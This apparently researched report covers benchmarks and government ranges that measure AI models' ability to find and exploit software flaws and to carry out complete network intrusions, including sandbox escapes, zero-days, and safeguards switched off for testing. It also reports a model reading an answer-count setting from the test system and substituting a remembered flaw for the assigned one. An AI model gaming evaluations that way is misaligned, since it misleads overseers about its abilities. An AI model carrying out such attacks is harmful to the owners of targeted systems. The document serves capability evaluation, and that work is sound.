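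Three of the four models that failed the first exploit task had understood the flaw but could only make the program crash. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex, refused to try. The improvement between the two years is hard to measure because the second round included only strong models and ran them as agents, while in the first round a researcher typed in the models' suggestions by hand. Comparing discovery with exploitation within 2026 is fairer, and on tasks of this size the models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

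The results were much worse on real software. Forescout gave the eight models an old version of OpenNDS, a program that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Forescout already knew of serious flaws in this version and had removed some of the easier ones to make the test harder. Over five runs each, 40 in total, the models found a real flaw of the requested kind in five runs and found none in seven. In the other 28, they reported flaws that did not exist or that an attacker could not exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 had three of the five successes, including a flaw that Forescout's analysts had missed.

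Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, was one of the two that had passed all four small tasks, but it raised a false alarm in every run on OpenNDS. Its success at spotting flaws in a few lines of code did not predict its success in a full program, and its skill at exploitation was not much of a predictor either. Tasks labelled "discovery" can differ greatly in difficulty, so the size of the search matters as much as the label.

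### Astra's zero-days

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing discovery and exploitation together on some of the hardest targets available. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes expert-led assessments in which Astra had to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel and then exploit them. Company experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results but could not offer ideas or steer its search. Astra had the source code, web access and common research tools, and it could use up to 64 sub-agents.

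In the browser, Astra found several zero-days and, after 29 hours, had built an exploit that ran code outside the sandbox. The experts then realised their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. In the operating system, it found several more zero-days and developed an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control, all within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that the model meets the company's Critical threshold.

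Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides outside support for part of this. Irregular saw the model find and exploit zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices, though some targets had protections switched off. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI has withheld the names and configurations of the products it tested Astra on, so outsiders cannot tell whether Irregular's fully hardened targets were better protected than OpenAI's or whether Astra had less time and fewer sub-agents to attack them.

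The expert-led assessments do not score discovery separately, and OpenAI reports the total time without dividing it between searching and building the exploit. OpenAI measured discovery separately with SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of 183 flaws from two browser engines. A secondary account, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra at 85.4% on this benchmark and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 79.1%. On a set of recent flaws that the models had to exploit, the same table lists Astra at 39.0% and Sol at 11.5%. Sol was thus already close to the top of the discovery test when it could exploit relatively few flaws, much as Opus 4.6 had been with Firefox. However, the two benchmarks contain different flaws, and a score near the maximum leaves little room to show improvement.

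### How long the warning lasted

A high discovery score would be a useful early warning if exploitation reliably followed and left developers enough time to prepare. Firefox is the clearest case. On March 6, 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that the gap between discovery and exploitation was unlikely to last "very long". According to Epoch AI, selected organisations received Mythos Preview on April 7. The public therefore had about a month's warning. Anthropic must have known somewhat earlier, since it had internal versions of the model before the release.

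The warning looks longer if it starts with the first zero-days that agents found in open-source projects. GPT-5, which found 22 of them for CyberGym, came out in August 2025, eight months before Mythos Preview. But to count in that search, a flaw only had to crash a program, and few of the projects were as well defended as a browser. An observer in 2025 could reasonably have expected browser exploits to follow eventually, but could not have predicted when from the number of zero-days.

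BountyBench showed the reverse of the Firefox result, in which finding a flaw was cheaper than exploiting it. Its agents could exploit many flaws that they could not find, and every agent spent more on Detect than on Exploit. The type of flaw probably explains much of this difference. Once an agent is told about a missing permission check in a web application, abusing it may take only a few ordinary requests, while a memory error in a browser requires much more work before it gives an attacker any control. The rules also differed, since a Detect run had to hit one of a few known flaws, while any new flaw counted in Firefox. Forescout's first round had a smaller exception, in which two models completed both exploit tasks with a researcher's help, although they had only partly understood one of the flaws in the discovery tasks.

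A high discovery score can therefore give early warning of exploitation only where exploitation is the harder step. In the best-documented case, Firefox, a developer that waited for a high discovery score before starting work on safeguards would have had about a month's warning. For web applications like those in BountyBench, it might have had none.

### Hints, false reports and remembered flaws

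Some tests give away more of the answer than their designers intend. One CyberGym description named the faulty function and the exact condition that triggered the flaw, and the agent began by searching the code for those words. That much detail suits a test of reproducing a known flaw but makes the task useless as a test of discovery. Even a task with no description usually tells the agent that a flaw exists, which nobody searching real software knows in advance. Epoch AI mentions a claim by the startup AISLE that small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic credited Mythos Preview with finding. If testers show a model only the relevant code, they have already done most of the searching.

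Information can also leak through the test environment. In a biology evaluation, OpenAI found that early versions of Astra had worked out how many correct answers each question had from a test-system setting with "single_true" in its name. File names or settings in a security test could similarly point to the flaw.

False reports cause the opposite problem, because they make an agent appear to discover more than it did. Forescout also used RAPTOR, an open-source set of agents and scanning tools, on the latest version of OpenNDS. RAPTOR raised 72 alerts and rejected 66 of them itself. A second agent, which could test the remaining six on a running copy, rejected four more, leaving two real flaws. Counting all 72 alerts as discoveries would have overstated the total by a factor of 36. The drop was smaller in CyberGym's open search, where 72 crashes came down to 25 separate flaws after the team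 removed duplicates and checked the causes.

A scoring rule can hide false reports even when the tester has identified them. Forescout based each model's overall result on its best run out of five. Gemini 3 Pro therefore passed the OpenNDS test with one correct run, three false alarms and one run that found nothing. Someone who had to check all of its reports would rate it much lower.

Automatic graders make mistakes too. SEC-bench Pro's public grader is meant to confirm that an agent's demonstration depends on the intended flaw, but OpenAI found that it could not trace the cause accurately enough, which limited the score any model could reach. OpenAI added a second agent that reads the record of the run and checks whether repairing the intended files stops the demonstration from working. This should make grading more accurate, although the score now depends partly on another model's judgement.

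Testing a model on old flaws is a problem because it may remember them. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the published browser-engine flaw that OpenAI gave it, but recalled a different published flaw and used that one to run its own code. Astra scored 100% on the benchmark, and OpenAI thinks earlier exposure to published flaws may have inflated the result. Tests of discovery are even more vulnerable, since a model that remembers a flaw can skip most of the work of finding it.

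Evaluators can check whether a model is relying on memory by comparing its results on flaws published before and after the end of its training data. CyberGym found no statistically significant difference for the four models it compared. Three had almost identical rates, but GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones. This difference could be due to chance, but 142 newer flaws may also be too few to detect a real effect of that size. The comparison used level 1, where every model had a description of the flaw and so needed its memory less. At level 0, GPT-4.1 reproduced five of the 142 newer flaws, which matches its 3.5% rate on the whole set and suggests that its few discoveries did not come from memory. In BountyBench, $7,920 of the $9,700 in detected bounties also came from flaws published after the models' training data ended.

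Unknown flaws are the safest choice because no model can have read about them. Very recent flaws are the next best. OpenAI collected 20 serious flaws in the same browser engine that had become public after Astra's training data ended. On this set, Astra scored far below its 100% on the older flaws, although the newer ones may simply have been harder. The new set did not separate discovery from exploitation either, because during the test Astra found two zero-days nobody had asked it to look for and used them in its exploits.

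## Grading how far an exploit gets

Building an exploit takes several steps, and a test that records only the final result does not show how many an agent completed. In *ExploitGym*, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3 of the 185 tasks set in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and several other browsers. The 182 failures could have come at the first step or the last. An agent that fails only at the last step may need only a slightly better model or some human help, while one that cannot trigger the flaw is much further from a working attack.

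Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley designed *ExploitBench*, released in May 2026, to record how far an agent gets in exploiting a flaw. It uses 41 known flaws in V8 and leaves the engine's normal defences switched on. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw, even though the repairs are already public. The agent receives V8's source code, a short description of one flaw and the repair, but no input that triggers the flaw. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool use. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of time or money because AI providers differ in speed and price for reasons unrelated to a model's skill. They gave each model three runs per flaw and credited it with anything it achieved in any of them.

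### What each tier establishes

The benchmark has 16 checks, grouped into five tiers.

| Tier | Checks | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Reach (tier 5) | 2 | The agent's input runs the code that the repair changed |
| Trigger (tier 4) | 3 | The input makes the flawed version crash or misbehave detectably |
| Control inside the sandbox (tier 3) | 4 | The agent can use the flaw to read or change the engine's data in a controlled way |
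| Control outside the sandbox (tier 2) | 5 | The agent can read or change memory that the engine's defences should protect |
| Full control (tier 1) | 2 | The agent can redirect the program and run code of its own choosing |

The sandbox in this table is a barrier within V8 that confines the damage from a flaw, and it is separate from the browser-wide sandbox in the Firefox tests. The final check requires running the attacker's own code, but passing it does not mean taking over the computer. Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking control of one browser tab.

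The tiers correspond roughly to how urgently defenders respond. Brumley describes this on the blog of Bugcrowd, a security company he works with, which sells training environments to AI developers. If somebody has only triggered a flaw, a security team would typically ask for a fix but not give it high priority. If an attacker can reach memory outside the sandbox, the fix becomes a high priority, though it may not justify an emergency update. Once somebody has shown full control, defenders usually want an immediate fix.

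### Automatic checks and model judges

A program does all the grading in ExploitBench. For the lower tiers, it runs the agent's input and looks for measurable effects, in some cases by comparing the flawed version of V8 with the repaired one. For the higher tiers, it sets challenges whose answers change every time, so an exploit can pass only by using the capability it is supposed to have. The exploit must succeed in three rounds under different conditions. In an audit of 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that used a fixed value where a real exploit would have had to compute a new one, but none earned credit for the fixed value.

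Lee and Brumley chose these checks over a model's judgement partly because an agent can claim a power it never demonstrated. They also argue that a model judge adds its own biases and errors, and may reach different verdicts on the same submission. Inconsistent verdicts are a particular problem when developers use a benchmark for training, since the model being trained learns from the errors too.

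However, a check that confirms an exploit gained a certain power may not confirm which flaw it used. For example, GPT-6 Astra still earned full credit when it used a flaw it remembered instead of the one it was given. ExploitGym uses a model judge to catch such substitutions.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 captured similar numbers of flags in ExploitGym, 226 and 210, but the judge accepted 157 of Mythos Preview's exploits and only 120 of GPT-5.5's. Wang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, regard the rejected exploits as evidence of ability too. In most of these cases, the agent came across a stronger flaw nearby while studying the intended one. More rarely, it judged the intended flaw useless and searched for another. A test of exploitation can therefore produce evidence of discovery, although the agent may have learned of some flaws in old software before the test.

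Wang and colleagues tested the reliability of such judges by comparing two of them with human labels on 58 exploits. The judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the humans on all 58, and the one built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. The Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits it should have rejected, both of which exploited an unrelated flaw. In most of the main experiment, the researchers used both judges and had humans settle disagreements, but only the Claude judge graded Mythos Preview. At that error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to change the ranking.

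These results weaken the general case against model judges, at least for identifying which flaw an exploit used. Automatic checks are still better for establishing what power an exploit gives, so a benchmark could sensibly use both.

### Where two models separate

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 both reached the repaired code for all 41 flaws. They differed more at each later tier. Each percentage below is the share of flaws counted at one tier that also counted at the next, assuming that a model passes through the tiers in order.

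| Tier | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger | 37 (90%) | 27 (66%) | 24 (59%) |
| Control inside the sandbox | 35 (95%) | 13 (48%) | 12 (50%) |
| Control outside the sandbox | 21 (60%) | 2 (15%) | 0 (0%) |
| Code execution | 18 (86%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (no rate) |

Mythos Preview triggered about one and a half times as many flaws as Opus 4.7. It gained control inside the sandbox on nearly three times as many, and only Mythos Preview got any further. A benchmark that counted only triggers would have reported 90% for Mythos Preview and 59% for Opus 4.7, without showing that Mythos Preview completed 18 exploits and Opus 4.7 completed none. Multiplying Mythos Preview's four rates gives 44%, its overall rate of 18 out of 41.

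Opus 4.7 has no rate for the final step because it never reached the previous one. The zero in the last row doesn't show that it would have failed if it had started with control outside the sandbox. Testing that would require a separate task that starts from there, much as known-vulnerability tasks test exploitation without requiring discovery.

The sample of 12 flaws is also small. If Opus 4.7 had a 20% chance of getting past the sandbox on each flaw, independently, it would still fail on all 12 about 7% of the time. If its chance were 60%, which was Mythos Preview's rate, 12 failures in a row would be extremely unlikely. The gap between the two models at this step is therefore real, but 12 failures are too few to conclude that Opus 4.7 never gets past the sandbox.

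The sandbox was the hardest step for Mythos Preview as well. Its escape rate was 60% on the full counts. Lee and Brumley describe the rate as close to 100%, but they calculate it only for the 21 flaws on which Mythos Preview did escape. For single runs, the rate is lower than 60%, since Mythos Preview gained control inside the sandbox in 99 runs and outside it in 41. The count of 18 complete exploits likewise uses the best of three attempts. On the median flaw among those 18, it succeeded in two of three runs.

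These rates all assume that the tiers are nested, meaning a flaw counted at one tier also counts at every tier below it. Lee and Brumley write that each tier "strictly enables the next", but their instructions to the agents describe the abilities as independent and let an agent pursue a higher tier without first passing the lower ones. In one published run, Mythos Preview gained control inside the sandbox before it passed the crash check.

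Without assuming that the tiers are nested, the counts give only a range for each step's success rate. Mythos Preview triggered 37 of 41 flaws and gained control inside the sandbox on 35, so at least 31 must be in both groups. Its rate from triggering to control is therefore between 84% and 95%. Its rate from control inside the sandbox to getting past it is between 43% and 60%. For Opus 4.7, the rate from triggering to control inside the sandbox could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, because its groups of 24 and 12 flaws need not overlap. Its zeros at the top two tiers do not depend on nesting, so the main contrast between the models remains.

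The partial scores also distinguish models that an all-or-nothing test would score the same. In the main runs, none of the eight publicly available models executed code on any flaw. Five of them gained control inside the sandbox, on 3 to 16 flaws each, and the other three never did. Only GPT-5.5 got further than that in these runs, without executing code, but it did execute code on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool.

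Tier scores are easy to misreport, though. According to Bugcrowd's post, GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox on about half of the flaws, but according to the paper, it did so on two. Bugcrowd may have drawn on later runs, or it may have confused two tiers, since GPT-5.5 gained control *inside* the sandbox on 22 of the 41 flaws when the testers added prompts during the run.

### One success condition for many kinds of software

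ExploitGym covers a broad range of software but does not give partial scores. Its 898 tasks cover 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent starts with an input that already triggers the flaw, but it does not normally see the fix. In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt of up to two hours and switched off several standard defences.

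Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. None of the other four models succeeded on more than 15. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on ordinary programs and on V8, but GPT-5.5 exploited more kernel flaws, 22 to 12. A benchmark confined to V8 would not have shown this difference, or how little the models' successes overlapped. GPT-5.5 solved 26 tasks that no other model solved in the two-hour runs.

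Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the defences switched on. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. So most exploits that worked in the main experiment would have failed against software with its usual protections, at least without further work. Mythos Preview's 45 successes are still a serious result, because they show that the model could sometimes adapt to defences that engineers have spent decades developing.

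On V8 with its defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of ExploitGym's 185 flaws (9%) and 18 of ExploitBench's 41 (44%). In ExploitBench, the model had three attempts and saw the repair, whereas ExploitGym retested it only on flaws it had already exploited without defences. The choice of flaws probably matters too. Many of ExploitGym's came from automated crash reports, and some may be impossible to exploit, while ExploitBench took its flaws from a list that tracks V8 exploits. Neither percentage is a general estimate of how often the model can exploit a flaw in V8.

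Under the single success condition, Opus 4.7 solved only 7 tasks across all of ExploitGym, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. The lower score does not necessarily mean that the newer model was less skilled, because the transcripts show that it often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was unexploitable. It spent an average of 14 minutes on tasks that allowed 120. Partial scores would have shown how far it got before stopping, although not whether it could have got further.

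More time helped the strongest model considerably. In a separate experiment with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview solved 204 tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 16. Opus 4.6 made nearly all its progress in the first half-hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks near the end. A model that fails at two hours could therefore be stuck or still making progress, and its pass-or-fail score would be the same in either case.

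ExploitGym is more useful for estimating how broad an agent's exploitation skills are and for helping defenders judge whether a particular flaw is dangerous. ExploitBench is better for finding the step that stops a model and for detecting improvement before the model produces a complete exploit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that requiring code execution ignores partial progress, including results that are serious in themselves, such as the ability to read protected memory. OpenAI has since turned some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks into a honeypot test.

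### What the tiers leave out

ExploitBench barely tests discovery, because the agent can see from the repair which lines were faulty. Every model reached the repaired code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws, and Lee and Brumley consider those scores uninformative by themselves. Many of the repairs include a test that exercises the flaw, which also helps with the trigger tier. The benchmark imitates an attack on people who have not yet installed a published repair, but a high score is weak evidence that the model could have found the flaw itself.

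The trigger checks miss some kinds of flaw. V8's compiler translates a web page's code into faster instructions while the page is running. Flaws in it often produce wrong instructions without an immediate crash, so the checks have nothing to detect. An agent could understand such a flaw well and still earn no credit for triggering it. The counts at that tier are therefore too low by an unknown amount.

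The averages also depend on the mix of flaws, and a different selection of 41 could have raised or lowered the publicly available models' scores considerably. Those models did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs in a browser, and never gained control inside the sandbox with a compiler flaw. Mythos Preview's 18 complete exploits were spread across WebAssembly flaws, compiler flaws and an older set of bugs.

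Requiring exploits to pass all three rounds undercounts those that work only some of the time, which might be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. On the other hand, exploits that pass the highest tier are tested on a known version of V8 in a prepared environment. Lee and Brumley do not test whether an exploit would work when the V8 version is uncertain, avoid security software or keep its access afterwards. They warn against reading the scores as success rates in real attacks.

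The design also takes a lot of work to extend. ExploitGym's flag works for almost any target where code execution would reveal it, but several of ExploitBench's checks depend on how V8 works, so a version for another browser engine would need new checks.

### A perfect score within four months

On September 3, 2026, less than four months after the ExploitBench paper, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on the test, even at the lowest reasoning effort tried. In its launch announcement, OpenAI listed scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. The test can no longer measure improvement beyond Astra.

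These percentages are average scores across the 41 flaws, not the share of flaws exploited. OpenAI gives a model five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any attempt achieves code execution. Otherwise, the model's score is the number of different checks it passed, divided by 16. The three lowest tiers contain nine checks, so a model that never got past the sandbox could still score 56%. To average 78.5%, Sol must have got past the sandbox on at least 21 flaws.

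Other testers summarise the results differently, so a reader who sees only "ExploitBench score" cannot tell which measure a developer means. Epoch AI charts the average share of checks that a model passes across its runs, and Generality Labs' packaged version of *ExploitBench* reports the rate of code execution separately. Suppose a model passes four checks in its first run on a flaw, six in its second, and achieves code execution in its third. OpenAI's rule gives it 100%. Averaging the three runs, with the successful one counted as the full 16 points, gives 54%, and the code execution rate is 33%.

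OpenAI built its newer set of 20 V8 flaws because Astra might have memorized the old ones. On this set, agents had to execute code in V8 and in official Chrome releases. Astra scored 39.0%. OpenAI notes that some of the flaws may not permit code execution under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible.

The fall from 100% to 39.0% probably exaggerates the role of memory, because part of it may come from a change in the scoring rule. The old score counted a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded. The new one is presumably an average over repeated attempts, since 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which is not a whole number. A model with a 39% chance of success on every attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time. That figure would be lower in practice because some flaws are much harder than others.

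The turn limit had also become a problem by then. In May, Lee and Brumley argued that the public models were not failing for lack of turns, because many stopped well before 300. But OpenAI attributes Sol's original score of 5.5% on the newer flaws to the 300-turn limit, and says the model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. A benchmark with a fixed turn limit will increasingly understate what models can do as they learn to use longer runs.

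ExploitGym still has room to measure progress. On a revised version with 869 tasks and no internet access during runs, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. However, the benchmark's designers believe that only 60–70% of the flaws can lead to code execution. If they are right, the maximum score is also 60–70%, and Astra has already solved 61–71% of the solvable tasks.

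## Testing a complete attack

An agent that can build an exploit still has to find the flaw, reach it on the target system and then continue to its final goal. Evaluators usually can't calculate the chance of a complete attack by multiplying the scores for each stage, because real attacks seldom meet the conditions this requires: success at one stage doesn't affect success at the next, any failure ends the attack, and only one route exists.

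### Why stage scores do not multiply

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and an agent passes each step 95% of the time when tested on it alone. If all three conditions held, the agent would complete the attack in 19% of runs. Each of the other rows below relaxes one condition and keeps the average pass rate at 95%.

| Assumption | Chance of a complete attack |
|---|---|
| One route, one try at each step, no link between steps | 19% |
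| The agent can retry each failed step once | 92% |
| The agent can try a second, separate route of 32 steps | 35% |
| In half of all runs the agent passes every step; in the rest it passes each step 90% of the time | 52% |

Retries make the most difference because an independent second try cuts the failure rate at each step from 5% to 0.25%. In practice the gain would be smaller, since an agent often fails again for the same reason. The last row shows how the result changes when stages are linked. An agent might understand a network's layout early in some runs and misread it in others, so its failures would cluster in the runs where it misread the layout, and the other runs would succeed.

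The product can also be too high. The agent gets a clean start in a stage test, but in a complete attack it has to deal with the effects of its earlier steps, such as a crashed service or a nearly exhausted budget. Some of the flaws it discovers may also not help it reach its goal. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces a benchmark of attacks on real systems, gives three reasons: the faulty code may not run in the target's configuration, an attacker's input may not reach it, or the flaw may not combine with others into a route to the goal.

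Published stage scores are often not probabilities of passing a stage. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) scored attacks on web applications separately from what an agent does once it has a foothold in a company's network. The best system tested, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex agent, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. More concrete hints raised these rates to 33.0% and 46.3%. Multiplying the two rates without hints gives 5%, but that figure has no clear meaning. The web tasks cover 110 flaws in 15 applications, or about seven per application, and an attacker may need only one of them to get in. If the agent had an independent 16.1% chance of exploiting each flaw, and any one flaw would let it in, it would get into roughly 70% of the applications. The true figure is probably lower, because some flaws would not give it a foothold and its successes may cluster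 in the easier applications.

The other score, 31.7%, has a similar problem. The benchmark's tasks inside networks appear to correspond to its 156 internal machines, so the score would be the share of those machines the agent compromised, not the share of the eight networks it took over. Liu and colleagues also found that results varied between repeated runs and that agents failed when they had to chain several steps together. They concluded that the systems they tested could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. Later models have done much better on complete attacks.

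### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones tests a complete attack on a small corporate network, and AISI counts both finished runs and completed steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and for a later checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Completed runs | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
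| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Plotted on a chart, without a stated figure |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Plotted on a chart, without a stated figure |

Combining the two measures gives an estimate of how far the unfinished runs got. Mythos Preview's three finished runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18 steps. That average doesn't show whether those runs all stopped at the same difficult step or at different ones.

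If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the run, an average of 22 steps would imply a completion rate of about 46%, and an average of 16 about 22%. Three completions in ten runs are compatible with 46%. Opus 4.6, however, never completed the range, which suggests that some later steps are harder than the early ones, although bad luck over a small number of runs could also explain this.

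Ten runs are also too few to distinguish models with similar success rates. Two models with the same true success rate would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time, so the later checkpoint's result on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement. Its result on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, is more convincing. AISI reports that the checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no model had completed it before.

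These rates also depend on how many tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, the agent is allowed to use. AISI allowed up to 100 million and found that performance would probably still improve with more. A larger budget gives an agent more room to recover from mistakes, an ability that a test of one isolated step may hardly measure.

The Last Ones omits two parts of an intrusion by design, since the agent starts with access to the network and AISI planted a route for it to find. A completed run is therefore evidence that the agent can follow a planted chain of weaknesses, but not that it can find a way through a network whose designers tried to keep intruders out.

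### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to test models on that harder task. The range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to test whether models can "autonomously discover and exploit an attack path" in a network without a planted one. The test therefore combines discovery and exploitation, and its designers did not know of an attack path in advance.

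AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that both models solved the range in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. The times and costs below come from Constantin.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
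| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solution | No solution |

An unrelated fault in the test equipment cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared this with the five months AISI spent on the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent that time building the test, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster the AI is than human attackers.

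Failures are harder to interpret when evaluators don't plant a route, because a secure enough network might not have one. The Astra models succeeded, so this network did have a route. Sol's failures therefore reflect a limit of the model under AISI's conditions, although AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### The head start

A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. The models had no login credentials, but according to Thesis9, AISI compares their position to that of an intruder already inside the network, which it calls "assumed compromise". The runs therefore didn't test whether the models could enter the network from outside.

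Twelve successes in 12 runs do not reveal this gap, but it is obvious once the result is divided by stage.

| Stage | Evidence from GPT-6.2 Astra's runs |
|---|---|
| Entering from outside | Untested, because the model began with internal access |
| Finding a route through the network | Completed in all 12 runs, starting without credentials |
| Exploiting the route to reach the goal | Completed in all 12 runs |
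| Avoiding defenders who respond | Untested, because the range had automated controls but no active security team |
| Keeping access or causing damage on a live network | Untested |

The 12 successes imply, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate is above about 78% when it starts inside, as it did in these runs. They don't usefully limit its success rate for an attack from outside, because the runs didn't test how often it could get in. If it could get in only one time in ten, its overall success rate might be about 10%, and if it always got in, the rate might be close to 100%. More runs with the same mistake would narrow only the estimate for the inside start.

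Even with a good estimate of the entry rate, evaluators could not simply multiply it by the results from these runs, because the chance of finishing depends on where the first stage leaves the agent. An agent that broke in by itself might gain control of a machine and a set of passwords, which is more than the mistake provided. It might also end up on an isolated machine with little access to anything else.

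The extra access may also have affected the search for a route by opening paths that the design review had closed. This would weaken the claim that the models defeated the network its designers intended. But it would not make the result unrealistic, since real networks also contain configuration mistakes their owners have missed.

AISI considers the results to support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold, in particular the condition about complete attacks on hardened targets. The models started with a foothold inside the target and reached the final goal. A critic could object that an attack that starts inside is not complete, though real attackers also begin from footholds, for instance after deceiving an employee. The results are convincing evidence of what these models could do with a foothold, but poor evidence that a person with no access could use a model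 to get into a similar company. OpenAI's rating doesn't depend on this point, because the company had already concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold, after the model's zero-day work on a browser and an operating system.

In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to test an outside start and an inside start separately. If a model succeeded in 4 of 12 runs from outside and all 12 from inside, entry would be its main obstacle. If it succeeded in 4 of 12 from both, most of the difficulty would be in the later stages.

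Other tests give some idea of how the missing defenders might matter. Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra on separate short tasks, where it averaged 100% success in both simulated network attacks and vulnerability research and exploitation. It scored 52% on evasion, the skill of staying unnoticed, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A range without active defenders therefore does not test the skill on which GPT-6 Astra scored lowest. Liu and colleagues included antivirus software, decoy machines and a monitoring operator in some of their ranges, and found that the agents set off decoys and left warning signs. An active security team would probably have stopped some of the Zero Energy runs, but we can't tell how many from these scores.

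### Real systems without a set route

Irregular designed FrontierCyber to give an agent a definite goal and let it find its own route. The agent attacks a real phone, router, database or software service, with its normal defences in place where the test set-up supports them. Each challenge fixes the system, the goal, and the agent's starting access, tools, information and budget. In one challenge, the agent starts with control of a phone app that has no special permissions, and it must obtain a file from the downloads folder. A hidden value, visible only once the agent reaches the goal, confirms success.

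Since the designers have planted no flaw, they don't know how hard a challenge is. They estimate this before any model attempts it, from features such as:

- how complex and readable the code is, and how closely experts have already examined it
- how often people have found flaws in it over time
- what access the agent starts with
- how many weaknesses it will probably have to combine, and how strong the defences are

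The estimate places the challenge in the Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite band. For a phone or another device, the designers start with the closest software they can score, such as the browser if the attack arrives through a web link. They then multiply that score by separate factors for the point of entry, the goal and the device's settings. This is a practical way to cover many combinations, but it assumes that the factors act independently, much as multiplying stage scores assumes that the stages do.

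After the runs, Irregular compares the estimates with the verified solutions, the partial progress and the routes that models found. This should correct many errors, but a challenge that no model solves could still be either very hard or impossible. Irregular therefore judges a model by its results across the whole suite. A large suite averages out random errors in the estimates, but it would not remove a consistent one, such as underestimating the difficulty of every challenge on a certain kind of device.

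FrontierCyber also gives an agent partial credit for finding a real flaw, building part of an exploit or combining several steps, even if it never reaches the goal. To detect this progress, FrontierCyber places markers in the system, such as an app with a unique name on a phone. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so if the name appears in the reasoning of a model attacking through the browser, the model has probably got past the browser's limits.

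ExploitBench can check its tiers automatically because its designers know which program and which flaw the agent is attacking. When the agent can choose its own route, some partial results need expert judgement. Irregular uses an AI grader, calibrated against expert grades, to help analyse the transcripts, but still requires objective proof of a full solution. Credit for partial progress is therefore likely to be less consistent than the count of completed attacks.

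In early runs, some models completed whole attacks, including an attack that combined several new flaws to reach private information on a phone. Other models found usable flaws but did not complete an attack.

However, real systems change, which changes what a score means. A challenge that tested discovery may become a known-vulnerability task once somebody publishes the flaw. Irregular therefore records a snapshot of the software versions, goals and grading rules, and advises comparing models only on the same snapshot at the same time. Results from June and September are not comparable even on the same snapshot, because information published in between may have made the challenges easier. The benchmark is thus better suited to ranking models tested together than to measuring progress over several years, unless evaluators rerun the older models each time.

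### What each kind of result adds

A completed attack shows directly that an agent can connect the stages. It also requires work that no stage score measures, such as deciding where to look next or what to do when a plan fails. In Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which Constantin says AISI had not seen in its ranges before. If separate scores had suggested that a complete attack was very unlikely, the observed successes would have been reason to reject that forecast, at least for the same starting point and defences.

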